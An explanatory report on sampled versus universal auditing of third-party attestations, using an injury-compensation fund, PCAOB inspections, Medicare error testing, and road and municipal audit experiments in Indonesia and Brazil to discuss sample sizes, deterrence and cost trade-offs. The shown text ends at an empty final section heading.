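# Sampled and universal auditing of third-party claims and attestations

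## Claims, attestations and the two ways of auditing them

An attestation is a signed statement by a third party that a claim is true. For example, a doctor attests that a patient has an injury, or an accountant attests that a company's figures are fair. People use attestations when whoever must act on a claim cannot easily check it. A benefits office cannot examine a patient's back, and a shareholder cannot count a manufacturer's stock. They rely on the doctor or accountant instead of the person making the claim, but doctors and accountants make mistakes, and a few of them lie. Auditors of attestations therefore check the evidence behind the signatures, either for every attestation or for only some.

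### The four roles

For example, a warehouse worker applies to a fund that compensates people for injuries at work, saying that lifting has damaged his back. His doctor signs a certificate saying so, and the fund relies on it to pay him. Some months later, a reviewer working for the fund checks whether the scans and notes support the certificate. The worker is the claimant, the doctor is the attester, the fund is the relying party, and the reviewer is the auditor.

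The same roles appear when an AI developer claims that a safeguard stops its model from helping anyone build a weapon. An outside evaluator tests the safeguard and certifies that it works, and a government department relies on the certificate to let its staff use the model. Someone acting for the department may then check the evaluator's tests and records. Real arrangements are less simple. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes custom contracts that let developers influence the timing and scope of an assessment.

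| Role | Injury fund | AI safeguard | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Injured worker | Developer | Company |
| Attester | Certifying doctor | Outside evaluator | Accounting firm |
| Relying party | The fund | Government department | Investors |
| Auditor | The fund's reviewer | Whoever checks the evaluator | Public inspector of accounting firms |

The word "auditing" can mislead here, because people call the firm that signs off a company's accounts its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for verifying a developer's claims. Both the accounting firm and the evaluator who verifies the developer's claims become attesters once somebody else checks what they signed. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the work of accounting firms, and its inspections are among the best-documented audits of attestations.

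In a universal audit, or full review, the auditor examines every attestation in the population, meaning the complete list to which the result will apply. The trust that paid claims in the American diet-drug settlement eventually audited this way. In a sampled audit, the auditor examines a randomly chosen part of the list and draws a conclusion about the rest. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains that accountants accept some uncertainty because examining everything takes time and money, but that they must examine all the data when the consequences of a wrong conclusion are too serious to accept that uncertainty. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, adds other cases that suit full examination, such as when there are only a few very large items or when a computer can run the check on the whole list.

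A full review can still miss false or missing information. The PCAOB points out that an accountant who asks every recorded debtor to confirm a debt will learn nothing about debts the company never recorded. Similarly, a fund that reads every certificate for a back injury, but checks only that a doctor has signed it, will pay many people whose backs are healthy.

### Random selection and selection by suspicion

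An auditor who cannot read everything might sensibly start with the files that look wrong. This is a good way to find bad attestations, but it reveals little about the others. If the reviewer picks the fifty strangest certificates and finds twenty unsupported, the fund cannot conclude that 40% of all its certificates are unsupported, because the reviewer chose those fifty for their strangeness. The PCAOB does not allow accountants to project results to the whole population from items they picked for a special characteristic.

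Random selection supports such a projection because chance has no view about which files are bad. The chances need not be equal, but the auditor must know them, and no item may have a chance of zero. (Accounting practice is looser. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish text of the international sampling standard, also admits samples picked by judgment, but reserves the name "statistical" for random selection evaluated with probability theory.)

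The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps random and risk-based audits separate. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it audits roughly 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and audits returns flagged by a risk model to collect money. It leaves the flagged audits out of its estimate of misreported individual income. The paper tests, on IRS data from 2006 to 2014, whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Picking the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in money but badly biased the estimate of non-compliance. The paper's alternative gives risky returns a higher chance of selection while keeping every chance known, and weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts for a hundred returns. The estimate is then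 unbiased, though it varies more from draw to draw.

PCAOB inspections show how selecting audits mostly by suspicion makes failure rates hard to interpret. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 of that accounting firm's audits. Inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team working on current topics chose the other four. In eight of the 64, the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence, and all eight were risk-based selections. The failure rate was therefore 12.5% of all inspected audits, 17% of the risk-based selections and zero among the random ones, but none of these is the failure rate of KPMG's audits in general. The board warns that its selection is not a representative sample. The random selections are also too few to establish a low failure rate, since if one in ten of all the firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of twelve would contain no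 deficient audits about 28% of the time. Selecting by risk doesn't always find deficient audits at a higher rate, either. In 2023, 11 of the 43 risk-based selections and 4 of the 15 others were deficient, which is practically the same rate, though the numbers are small.

The weakness matters most when someone tries to read a trend. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with unsupported opinions at the four largest firms fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. It puts the odds that luck explains the last drop at 1 in 14,000. That calculation suits random samples, but most of these audits were not chosen at random. Even if the odds are right, they rule out only luck. The firms may have improved, the inspectors may have picked different audits, or the board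 may have grown lenient. The post's author leans towards leniency but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. A random sample of the same size, drawn in the same way each year, would at least have removed the doubt about selection.

### Three purposes

A relying party may want to know how many of its attestations are unsupported, to discourage attesters from signing false ones, or to correct every false one. An audit that suits one aim can be nearly useless for another.

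Estimation needs a random sample, but for most uses the sample need not be enormous. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, pays doctors and hospitals on claims they submit themselves. According to *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reviewers check a stratified random sample of claims (divided into groups before the draw) each year to see whether Medicare's rules supported payment. The agency has cut the sample from 50,000 claims a year to 37,500, according to AAPC's *Industry Notes*, a trade newsletter. CMS (2026) estimated from such a sample that 6.55% of the payments in Medicare's traditional programme, or $28.83 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2025.

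Sampling deters carelessness even in attestations that nobody examines. A doctor who knows that the fund reads one certificate in twenty-five, but not which one, has a reason to take care over all of them, provided that the consequences of getting caught are serious enough. For this to work, attesters must be unable to predict or influence the selection. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* says that the board makes random selections in order to be unpredictable, and that the inspected firm has no influence over which audits the board picks. Choosing attestations that look suspicious can also deter, but only until attesters work out what looks suspicious. Brundage and colleagues expect that AI developers who anticipate an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. That is plausible, though they present it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

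A sample can give a good estimate of the failure rate while leaving most of the failures uncorrected. Suppose the injury fund holds 10,000 certificates, of which 500 are unsupported, and its reviewer reads 400 at random. She should find about 20 bad ones and can estimate the failure rate at about 5%, give or take two percentage points, which is accurate enough to set a budget or decide whether to tighten the rules. She can correct those 20, but the other 480 or so stay in the files, unidentified. If she doubles the sample to 800, the margin narrows to about one and a half points, but about 460 bad certificates remain. The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many certificates she reads, but the number of corrections depends on what fraction she reads, and she must read them all to be sure of finding all 500.

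Medicare separates correcting individual claims from producing its national estimate. AAPC reports that when reviewers finish with a claim but then drop it from the reduced sample, Medicare's contractor still adjusts the claim and pays or collects any difference. The claim doesn't count toward the estimate, but it can be corrected because someone has reviewed it.

Relying parties sometimes recover money on claims they never examined by extrapolating from a sample. In *Statistical Sampling in OIG Reviews*, a statistician for the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) explains that his office estimates a provider's total overpayment this way, and applies the estimate only to the group of claims from which it drew the sample. The estimate can roughly correct the amount owed between the government and a hospital, but it cannot identify which patients' claims were bad, which is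 what matters when each claim belongs to a different person, as with injured workers.

### Error, carelessness and fraud

An unsupported certificate may come from a doctor who misread a scan in good faith, one who signed without looking, or one who knew there was no injury. All three count equally in the failure rate. The PCAOB tells accountants to ask which kind they have found, because finding fraud ordinarily has wider implications than finding an error.

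Failure rates are therefore a bad measure of dishonesty. CMS states that its figures do not measure fraud. For Medicaid, the companion programme for people on low incomes, Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026) reports that 77.17% of improper payments were due to insufficient documentation, which does not generally point to fraud or abuse. An unsupported attestation can also be true, as when a worker has a ruined back but the doctor kept no notes. The PCAOB did not record an incorrect opinion in any of the eight deficient KPMG audits. It also explains that its inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are false, because they see the accountant's papers and the company's public disclosures but not the company's books.

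Fraud is usually harder than honest error for a sampling auditor to detect, partly because it clusters. A doctor prepared to invent one injury will probably invent more, while honest mistakes are usually scattered across the profession, though a doctor who has misunderstood the fund's rules will repeat the mistake on every form. Suppose the 10,000 certificates come from 200 doctors, 50 each, and 500 are bad. If the bad ones are scattered mistakes, a reviewer who visits eight doctors and reads everything they signed can expect to find about 20. If ten dishonest doctors wrote all 500, the same eight visits will miss all ten doctors about two times in three, and the fund will conclude that nothing is wrong. Drawing 400 single certificates from the whole pile avoids this problem, but the sample will then contain only about two bad certificates from each dishonest doctor, which look much like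 honest mistakes.

Clustering helps an auditor who notices it. IAASA observes that when deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, the auditor may examine every item with that feature, and that the pattern may indicate fraud. An attester's signature is one such feature, so a reviewer who records who signed each bad certificate can then check the other certificates that attester signed.

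Fraud also adapts to the audit, which honest mistakes do not. If the fund reads every certificate worth more than $50,000, a dishonest attester will certify injuries worth $49,000. If the reviewer checks for a scan, he will supply one. Selecting certificates at random defeats the first tactic but not the second, since he can put a scan in every file. The PCAOB does not expect accountants to be experts in authenticating documents, so a competent forgery can survive both sampled and universal audits. In AI, where this problem is openly acknowledged, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. Only an audit at the top grade can rule out significant deception by the developer. In January 2026 they judged the two highest of their four grades not yet feasible.

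### False acceptance and false rejection

An auditor can accept an unsupported claim (false acceptance) or reject a sound one (false rejection). She can make either error on a single certificate by misjudging the file. She can also make either error about a whole population, even if she judges every sampled file correctly, because the sample may by chance contain too few or too many bad files.

Accountants worry more about false acceptance than false rejection. The PCAOB reasons that an accountant who wrongly rejects a balance will do more work and ordinarily reach the right answer, so the mistake only adds work, while one who wrongly accepts a balance has failed at the job. This argument is sound where more work follows. But if a compensation fund wrongly rejects a doctor's certificate and closes the file, the error goes uncorrected, an injured man goes unpaid and the doctor is unfairly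 suspected. False acceptance costs the fund and whoever pays into it, and also the other claimants if the money is limited.

How far to lean either way is therefore a decision about who should carry the risk. In the HHS OIG interview, the statistician for the health department's inspector general says that the office resolves any sampling uncertainty in the provider's favour, so its estimates are almost always lower than a review of every claim would produce, and that providers keep their right to appeal. The government accepts some loss to avoid taking money it is not owed. With the weapon safeguard, a false rejection delays a product and hurts its developer, who knows about it and can argue back. But a false acceptance may harm people who have never heard of the certificate and cannot contest it.

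## Deciding what share to audit: cost and deterrence

How many certificates the injury fund should check depends on what a check costs, how much the fund loses when it misses a false certificate, and whether doctors and claimants behave better when they expect checks. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, popularised a simple rule for cases where checking doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Where checking does change behaviour, following the rule can be a mistake, and the size of the penalty matters as much as the number of checks.

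### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming considered a factory that buys parts from a supplier. Let k1 be the cost of checking one item, k2 the loss from each false item that gets through, and p the probability that an item is false. Checking an item saves p × k2 on average, so it is worth doing if p × k2 is greater than k1, or equivalently if p is greater than k1/k2. This comparison is the same for every item, so the factory should check either all of them or none. Deming called this the all-or-none rule, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter for quality engineers.

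Suppose the injury fund spends $200 to check a certificate and loses $5,000 on each unsupported one that it pays. The break-even failure rate is 200/5,000, or 4%. For 10,000 certificates, the combined cost of checks and losses is:

| Failure rate | Check none | Check half | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.5 million | $1.75 million | $2 million |
| 4% | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
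| 5% | $2.5 million | $2.25 million | $2 million |

Checking half is never the cheapest choice. It only averages the costs of the other two.

Deming's own examples, as retold by SPC for Excel, show that intuition can mislead. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought. Repairing a bad circuit later cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. With 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. A department store, by contrast, should have checked every transaction. Only one in a thousand contained a mistake, but a check cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one in two thousand.

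### When the failure rate is unknown

The rule assumes that a check catches every false item. If it catches only a fraction d, a check saves d × p × k2 on average, and the break-even rate rises to k1/(d × k2). A reviewer who catches only four out of every five unsupported certificates would raise the fund's break-even rate from 4% to 5%. Wrongly rejecting sound certificates raises the rate further if the fund counts the harm to honest claimants.

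A more serious difficulty is that the fund has to know p. The television factory could learn it almost for free, because it tested every finished set and a bad circuit made the set fail. When the fund pays a worker on an unsupported certificate, nothing later reveals the error. If the fund checks nothing because it believes the failure rate is 2%, it can't discover that the rate has risen to 10%. Even in manufacturing, SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

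A random sample can therefore be worth its cost, even though the rule seems to exclude sampling. Suppose the fund thinks its failure rate is either 1% or 9%, with equal odds. Without a sample, it should check everything, for $2 million, because checking nothing would cost $2.5 million on average. Suppose instead that it first checks 400 certificates at random, for $80,000. It should find about 4 bad ones if the rate is 1% and about 36 if the rate is 9%, so it can almost certainly tell which rate is true. If the rate is 9%, it checks the rest, and the total is still $2 million. If the rate is 1%, it stops after spending $80,000 and loses about $480,000 on the remaining bad certificates. The average cost, including the sample, is $1.28 million, which is $720,000 less than checking everything.

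The sample is valuable only because its result could change what the fund does next. If the fund were already sure that the rate was between 6% and 9%, it should check everything regardless of the sample's result. Uncertainty also matters little when the rate is close to break-even. A fund that checks everything when the true rate is 3.5% overspends by only $250,000 out of $2 million.

Deming disliked sampling each incoming batch of manufactured parts to decide whether to accept it, because he thought this wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would receive defective products (Baudin, 2017). His objection makes sense for a stable process with a known failure rate. If each part is good or bad independently of the others, a bad part in the sample is no reason to think worse of the rest of the batch. But bad certificates tend to cluster by doctor, so finding one is a reason to suspect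 others from the same doctor.

For the same reason, the fund should not apply the rule to an average if it can tell its attesters apart. When ten dishonest doctors wrote all 500 bad certificates, the overall rate is 5%, so under the rule the fund would check all 10,000, for $2 million. If the fund knew who the ten were, it could check only their 500 certificates, for $100,000, and avoid the same losses. Manufacturers similarly accept shipments from trusted suppliers unchecked and inspect everything from new or distrusted ones until quality improves, according to Baudin.

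### When checking changes behaviour

A person may be less inclined to lie if the claim might be audited. Suppose a claimant is considering a false claim that would gain him g if it succeeded. If the fund catches him, he has to return g and pay a penalty F. The fund audits a share a of claims at random, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability d.

The chance that he is caught is a × d. He then ends up F worse off than if he had never claimed, and otherwise he keeps g. On average he can expect to make

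(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × F,

which is the same as g − a × d × (g + F). Cheating therefore stops paying when a × d is greater than g/(g + F). With a gain of 100, a penalty of 400 and a detection chance of 0.8, a × d must exceed 100/500, or 0.2, so the fund must audit more than 25% of claims. The required share depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty beyond repayment (gain = 100, d = 0.8) | Share of claims at which cheating breaks even |
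|---|---|
| 0 | No share is enough |
| 25 | 100% |
| 100 | 62.5% |
| 400 | 25% |
| 900 | 12.5% |
| 1,900 | 6.25% |

If a relying party imposes no penalty beyond repayment, a cheat loses nothing by trying, even if it audits every claim. If audits catch 80% of false claims, he keeps the gain from one false claim in five, on average, and repays the rest. If audits catch every false claim, he breaks even.

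A low audit rate deters false claims only if the penalty is severe. If the fund reads one certificate in twenty-five and catches 80% of the false ones it reads, the penalty has to be more than thirty times the gain. Few funds could collect that from an injured worker, but the doctor who signed for him is easier to deter, because he may earn only a small fee for each certificate and can lose his licence. His risk also grows with each false certificate he signs. One has about a 3% chance of exposing him, but fifty have about an 80% chance of exposing him at least once. Random audits at a low rate can therefore deter doctors from routinely signing false certificates, although a single favour for a friend remains fairly safe.

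The formula is a simplification, because people misjudge their chances of getting caught and many would not lie for money even if they were sure to get away with it. Also, d must be the chance that an audit leads to a penalty, since a reviewer who strongly suspects a lie but cannot prove it deters almost nobody.

### Why audits should be random

The economist Gary Becker gave this way of thinking its modern form in a 1968 paper on crime, which treats offenders as people who weigh their gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment. The main reason for a relying party to audit more than a tiny share of claims is that the fine, F, is limited in practice. A worker with $3,000 in the bank cannot pay a fine of $150,000, and fines that large would ruin honest people whose files an auditor occasionally misjudges. Without these limits, Becker's approach would seem to favour a few checks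 backed by very large fines, because checks cost money and fines cost little to impose.

Robert Townsend's 1979 work on "costly state verification" concerns contracts in which one side knows how well a business has done and the other must pay to find out. If the investor must commit in advance to which reports he will verify, the best contract resembles a loan. He checks nothing while the borrower makes the fixed payment, and inspects the books whenever the borrower says he cannot pay. For the fund, this would mean auditing everyone who asks for money. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits generally do better, because if the penalty for lying is real, a chance of verification is enough to keep reports honest, and auditing every request wastes money. In their model, it also makes sense to reward people whom an audit finds truthful, which few relying parties do.

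Both results assume that the auditor keeps to its announced plan, but it will be tempted to cut back. If the fund audits enough to stop all cheating, its reviewers will find nothing, and someone will propose dismissing them to save money. Once they are gone, cheating becomes profitable again. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which the auditor and the potential cheat each choose the best response to the other. Neither "always audit" nor "never audit" is stable. In equilibrium, the fund audits just often enough that cheating breaks even, while the rate of cheating is just high enough for audits to do the same.

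The second condition is Deming's break-even rate again. With a check costing $200, a loss of $5,000 and a detection chance of 0.8, cheating settles at 5% of claims. A higher penalty does not reduce this rate in the model, because the fund responds by auditing less, which fully offsets the added deterrence. Cheaper or more accurate checks do reduce it, because they make auditing worthwhile at a lower rate of cheating. A fund that could commit to a fixed audit rate would do better still. If the penalty for a $5,000 false claim were $20,000, auditing slightly more than 25% of the 10,000 claims would cost a little over $500,000 and, in the model, would stop all deliberate cheating.

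Following Deming's rule is therefore dangerous for a relying party whose audits are working. Once the failure rate falls below the break-even rate, the party would stop auditing under the rule, even though the failure rate is low only because the audits continue. A penalty for fraud also does not prevent all honest mistakes, so the fund may need one audit rate to deter lies and a higher one to correct errors.

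A predictable sample loses its deterrent effect, even if it is large. If the fund announces that it reads every fourth certificate in order of arrival, anyone tracking the order knows that each certificate's chance of being audited is either 100% or zero, and a dishonest claimant will try to submit one that will be skipped. Announcing the overall rate does no harm and may help, because a risk deters only people who know about it. Ideally, the fund draws the sample only once submissions are final.

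### An experiment on village roads

The best-known experimental test of audit rates is *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), which studied 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme, funded through a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800 for infrastructure. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the spending. Ordinarily, a project had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency.

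Olken raised that chance to nearly 100% in 283 villages picked by lottery and left it unchanged in the other 325. Villages learned of the audit after receiving their allocation but before buying anything, so they could not respond by choosing a different project. He assigned whole subdistricts to be audited or not, because officials might otherwise have feared that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would visit theirs too. To make the threat credible, auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction. They audited all the chosen villages afterwards and read the findings aloud at public meetings.

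To measure theft, Olken sent out his own engineers, who were independent of the auditors. They dug ten square holes, 40 centimetres across, at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers for their prices and workers for their wages. Missing spending was the difference between what the village reported spending and what the engineers estimated the road had cost. Some sand always blows off the truck, so his team also built four short test roads, with nothing stolen, to measure how much material is normally lost.

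Missing spending on the main road items averaged 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. If the audits had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about six times in a hundred. When culverts, retaining walls and similar works are included, the difference is slightly larger, at about nine percentage points, and the statistical evidence is somewhat stronger. One adjustment for how Olken had grouped the subdistricts cut the estimated effect on the road alone to 4.8 points, which chance could explain. He settles on an effect of about eight points. The difference between the groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves, which depend on his estimates of normal wastage.

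The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, since villages that had already been audited did no better than those still waiting. Officials had been stealing by overstating quantities rather than prices, which anyone could look up, and the improvement came entirely from quantities. Aspects of road quality that cost little to improve, such as how well the surface was compacted, did not get better, so better building probably does not explain the result.

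### Why so much money was still missing

Almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for even where an audit was certain (a = 100%). The deterrence condition implies that either the chance of detection or the penalty was too small, and Olken finds evidence of both.

The auditors' marks for record-keeping were informative, since the engineers found less money missing in villages with better marks and had not shared their results with the auditors. The auditors reported some problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for seeking bids, and 17% lacked enough receipts. A missing receipt for cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that someone stole the cement. The auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any.

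The penalties were weak as well. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. More often, those caught stealing had to return the money publicly. F was therefore close to 0, apart from the shame and the risk of losing office. The prospect of an election appears to have mattered a good deal. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. The election dates were not random, so other differences between the villages may explain some of this drop, but the theory predicts such a drop when the penalty rises.

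Some of the dishonesty may also have moved elsewhere. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but did not ask who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it for pay; the overall rate among households was 30%. Perhaps relatives worked harder for a nervous project head. Olken leans towards the view that nepotism replaced theft, partly because people with many other social ties did not gain jobs in the same way, but he calls the evidence suggestive. An injury fund that audits only medical evidence could see a similar shift, for instance towards exaggerated claims for lost wages.

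### What the audits were worth

The audits saved more than they cost, although many officials went on stealing. Each audit cost about $335, or $366 including the time villagers spent at meetings, and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken also made a fuller calculation that includes the longer life of a road with more material in it, the economic cost of raising taxes to pay auditors, and, as a cost to society, the officials' lost takings. The net benefit was still about $250 per village, but this figure depends on more assumptions, notably that each dollar of stolen material destroys $3.41 of the road's value.

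The experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it cannot identify the best rate. Olken suggests that a rate of 50% or even 25% might achieve most of the benefit, and cites a study of call-centre employees in which extra monitoring had diminishing returns. If auditing a quarter of the villages had reduced theft by half as much as auditing all of them, each village would on average have saved $234 for about $84 in audit costs. The net gain of $150 would have been more than the $133 from auditing every village.

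But a quarter of the audits might not achieve half the effect. In the deterrence condition, each person has a threshold below which more auditing makes no difference, so a population's response depends on where those thresholds lie. If most village heads would behave only when the risk passed 60%, an audit rate of 25% would achieve very little. Where penalties are weak, as they were here, thresholds tend to be high.

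The study also covered only one round of projects. Olken notes that over time villages might build relationships with their auditors and find it easier to bribe them, in which case fewer audits with higher penalties could work better than auditing everyone.

### A trial at 25%

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes a later trial in Brazil that tested one of the intermediate rates. The researchers worked with the federal audit agency, which already chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Each municipality's risk of audit was therefore 25%, compared with roughly 5% a year elsewhere in the country.

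In public purchasing, the higher audit risk reduced the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points and the share of audited money involved in corruption by about 10. The second figure is cruder because audit reports often gave no amount for an irregularity, and the researchers then counted all the money under that inspection. The reduction came mostly from purchases where officials could restrict who could bid. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change.

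The same increase in risk had no detectable effect on health services or on cash payments to poor families. Zamboni and Litschig's explanation for the contrast largely matches the deterrence condition. Officials must document every step of a purchase, so an audit can produce evidence for a court, and the penalties include prison. When patients complain that a clinic was closed, the staff can say that it was open, and the worst they face is losing their jobs. There was little fraud to deter in the cash payments, probably because neighbours and local administrators can easily see how many children a family has. The researchers did not vary the penalties or the quality of evidence separately, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the results from Indonesia.

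The Brazilian result makes it more plausible that an audit rate well below 100% can deter, but it does not show the effect of the rates Olken left untested. The trial took place in another country, under other penalties, and relied on the auditors' own findings, whereas Olken used independent engineers. The agency audited only 30 of the high-risk municipalities. The mayors also knew when the period of extra risk would end, and Zamboni and Litschig cannot rule out that some corruption moved to a later date or to money the audits did not cover. To find the best rate, a relying party would have to assign several rates at random among similar attesters and measure the results in the same way for each.

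Deterrence can also fade. Zamboni and Litschig describe a study in Buenos Aires, where the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by about 15% when the city began to monitor them, but were only about 10% lower nine months later. In Puerto Rico, where municipalities could foresee their audits, those audited shortly before an election had about 67% less corruption than those audited shortly after one. The difference had disappeared by later audits.

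The difference between purchasing and health care in Brazil is probably the most useful finding for the injury fund. A certificate for a broken wrist resembles a purchase because an X-ray either supports it or doesn't. Auditing a quarter of such certificates could deter false ones if doctors risk their licences. A certificate for back pain is more like the complaint about the closed clinic, because the reviewer may doubt it but can rarely prove that the doctor lied. Auditing all such certificates instead of a quarter would not make lies easier to prove.

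## Drawing the sample and working out what it shows

Once the injury fund decides to audit at random, its reviewer has to choose which certificates to read and work out what they show about the rest. She should fix the list she will draw from, the definition of a failure and the number of checks before she opens a file. If she settles any of these after seeing some results, she can bias the result without meaning to.

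### The list, the unit and the failure

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Statistical Sampling* (2018), a guide for state investigators of Medicaid fraud, includes the case of a physician who charged for a separate consultation on more than 96% of claims. The investigators gathered the claims with that charge from 2014 to 2016, removed those that were cancelled or unpaid, numbered the remaining 2,100, and drew 50. They chose the claim rather than the patient as the sampling unit (the thing drawn and judged) because their reviewer would examine claims one at a time and the errors probably varied less between claims than between patients.

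A sample's result applies only to the list it was drawn from, so the list has to match the question. The Washington Health Care Authority, the state's Medicaid agency, leaves out claims on which it paid nothing, according to its *Sampling and Extrapolation Process* (2017). That makes sense for an agency trying to recover money. But if the injury fund wants to know how often doctors sign unsupported certificates, it should keep the claims it refused to pay, because those may also contain unsupported certificates.

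The PCAOB advises accountants who are looking for items missing from the list, such as a company's unrecorded debts, to sample from another source that would include them. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they can sample shipping documents and look for the matching entries in the accounts. The fund's reviewer could pick payments from the bank statements and trace each one to a certificate.

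Building a reliable list can take longer than the audit itself. Some American election officials check machine counts against randomly chosen paper ballots, and to draw the ballots fairly they need to know how many are in each batch. As Fuller, Harrison and Russell explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), errors in those numbers about as large as the winning margin can void the audit's guarantee. Officials can't take the numbers from the machines, because the machines are what they are auditing. In the paper's model, counting every batch by hand takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. The researchers propose weighing or measuring the stacks for a rough count, comparing this with the machines' figures, and counting only a random selection of batches by hand. For California at a 3%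 margin, the model predicts that this would make the most efficient kind of audit about 438 times faster. The fund could likewise test a doctor's own list of his certificates against a few independent counts.

The reviewer also needs a written definition of a failure. If a failure means that the scan and notes do not support the injury, she should decide in advance how to treat a scan from the wrong year or a missing file. Otherwise she will decide those cases already knowing whose certificate it is.

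### How many to read

The sample size depends on the failure rate the fund wants to detect and how sure it wants to be of detecting it. Inspectors who verify stocks of nuclear material start from the same two choices. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, their plans aim to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, with a required probability.

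Suppose a share p of the certificates is false and the reviewer reads n at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, or the chance that she finds at least one false certificate, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% are false, this reaches 95% at 299 certificates. The formula assumes that she returns each certificate to the pile before drawing the next. In practice she doesn't read the same one twice, and every sound certificate she removes leaves a slightly higher share of false ones behind. If D of the N certificates are false, the exact detection probability is

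If D of N claims are false and an auditor draws n of the N at random without replacement, the probability that the sample includes at least one false claim is 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)].

With 100 false certificates among 10,000, this reaches 95% at 294 checks. The number rises steeply as false certificates become rarer:

| False certificates among 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
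|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

When only one certificate is false, the reviewer's chance of finding it equals the share of certificates she reads. Veterinary authorities face the same limit when they declare a population free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal, which is impossible. All the figures here assume that the reviewer recognises a false certificate when she reads one.

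In small populations, the exact formula can save a lot of work. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the example of a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, the simple formula requires 99 swabs for a 95% chance of finding an infected animal, while the exact one requires 63.

In large populations the two formulas nearly agree, and the size of the population hardly matters, because each draw has about a 1% chance of picking a false certificate when 1% of certificates are false. To detect that failure rate with 95% probability, the reviewer needs 258 checks in a population of 1,000, 294 in 10,000, and 299 in a million. Population size also has little effect on the accuracy of an estimate. In an example from the HHS Office of Inspector General, a sample of 100 is accurate to within 9.5% for a list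 of 1,000 items and to within 10% for a list of 100 trillion.

This holds only if the fund cares about the share of certificates that are false. If it cares about the number, the sample it needs grows with the population. Finding at least one of 100 false certificates takes 294 checks among 10,000 certificates, but about 29,500 among a million.

Finding a false certificate does not prove that the failure rate is above the level the reviewer designed the sample to detect. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* gives the same warning about animal disease. If only ten of the 10,000 certificates were false, 294 checks would still find at least one of them about 26% of the time.

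### Drawing and recording

The reviewer numbers the certificates from 1 to 10,000, freezes the list and has a computer pick 294 numbers. The computer starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who enters the same seed into the same program gets the same selection. The HHS Office of Inspector General tells investigators to save the seed, the random numbers and the numbered list in its original order. It warns against Excel's ordinary random function, which gives no seed to re-enter. In the physician's case, a second person checked that the selected claims matched the numbers.

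A saved seed lets others repeat the draw, but it doesn't prove that the draw was fair. A reviewer who wanted to protect a friend could try seeds until one left out all of the friend's certificates. A doctor who learned the seed early could work out which of his files the reviewer would ask for. The fund can prevent both by having someone roll dice for the seed in front of witnesses once the list is final.

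The reviewer should then accept the sample she gets, even if it doesn't look random because, for example, it includes six certificates from one doctor. The HHS Office of Inspector General advises against discarding a sample and drawing again, because this makes it impossible to know each item's chance of selection. The margin of error already allows for unlucky draws.

### When every check comes back clean

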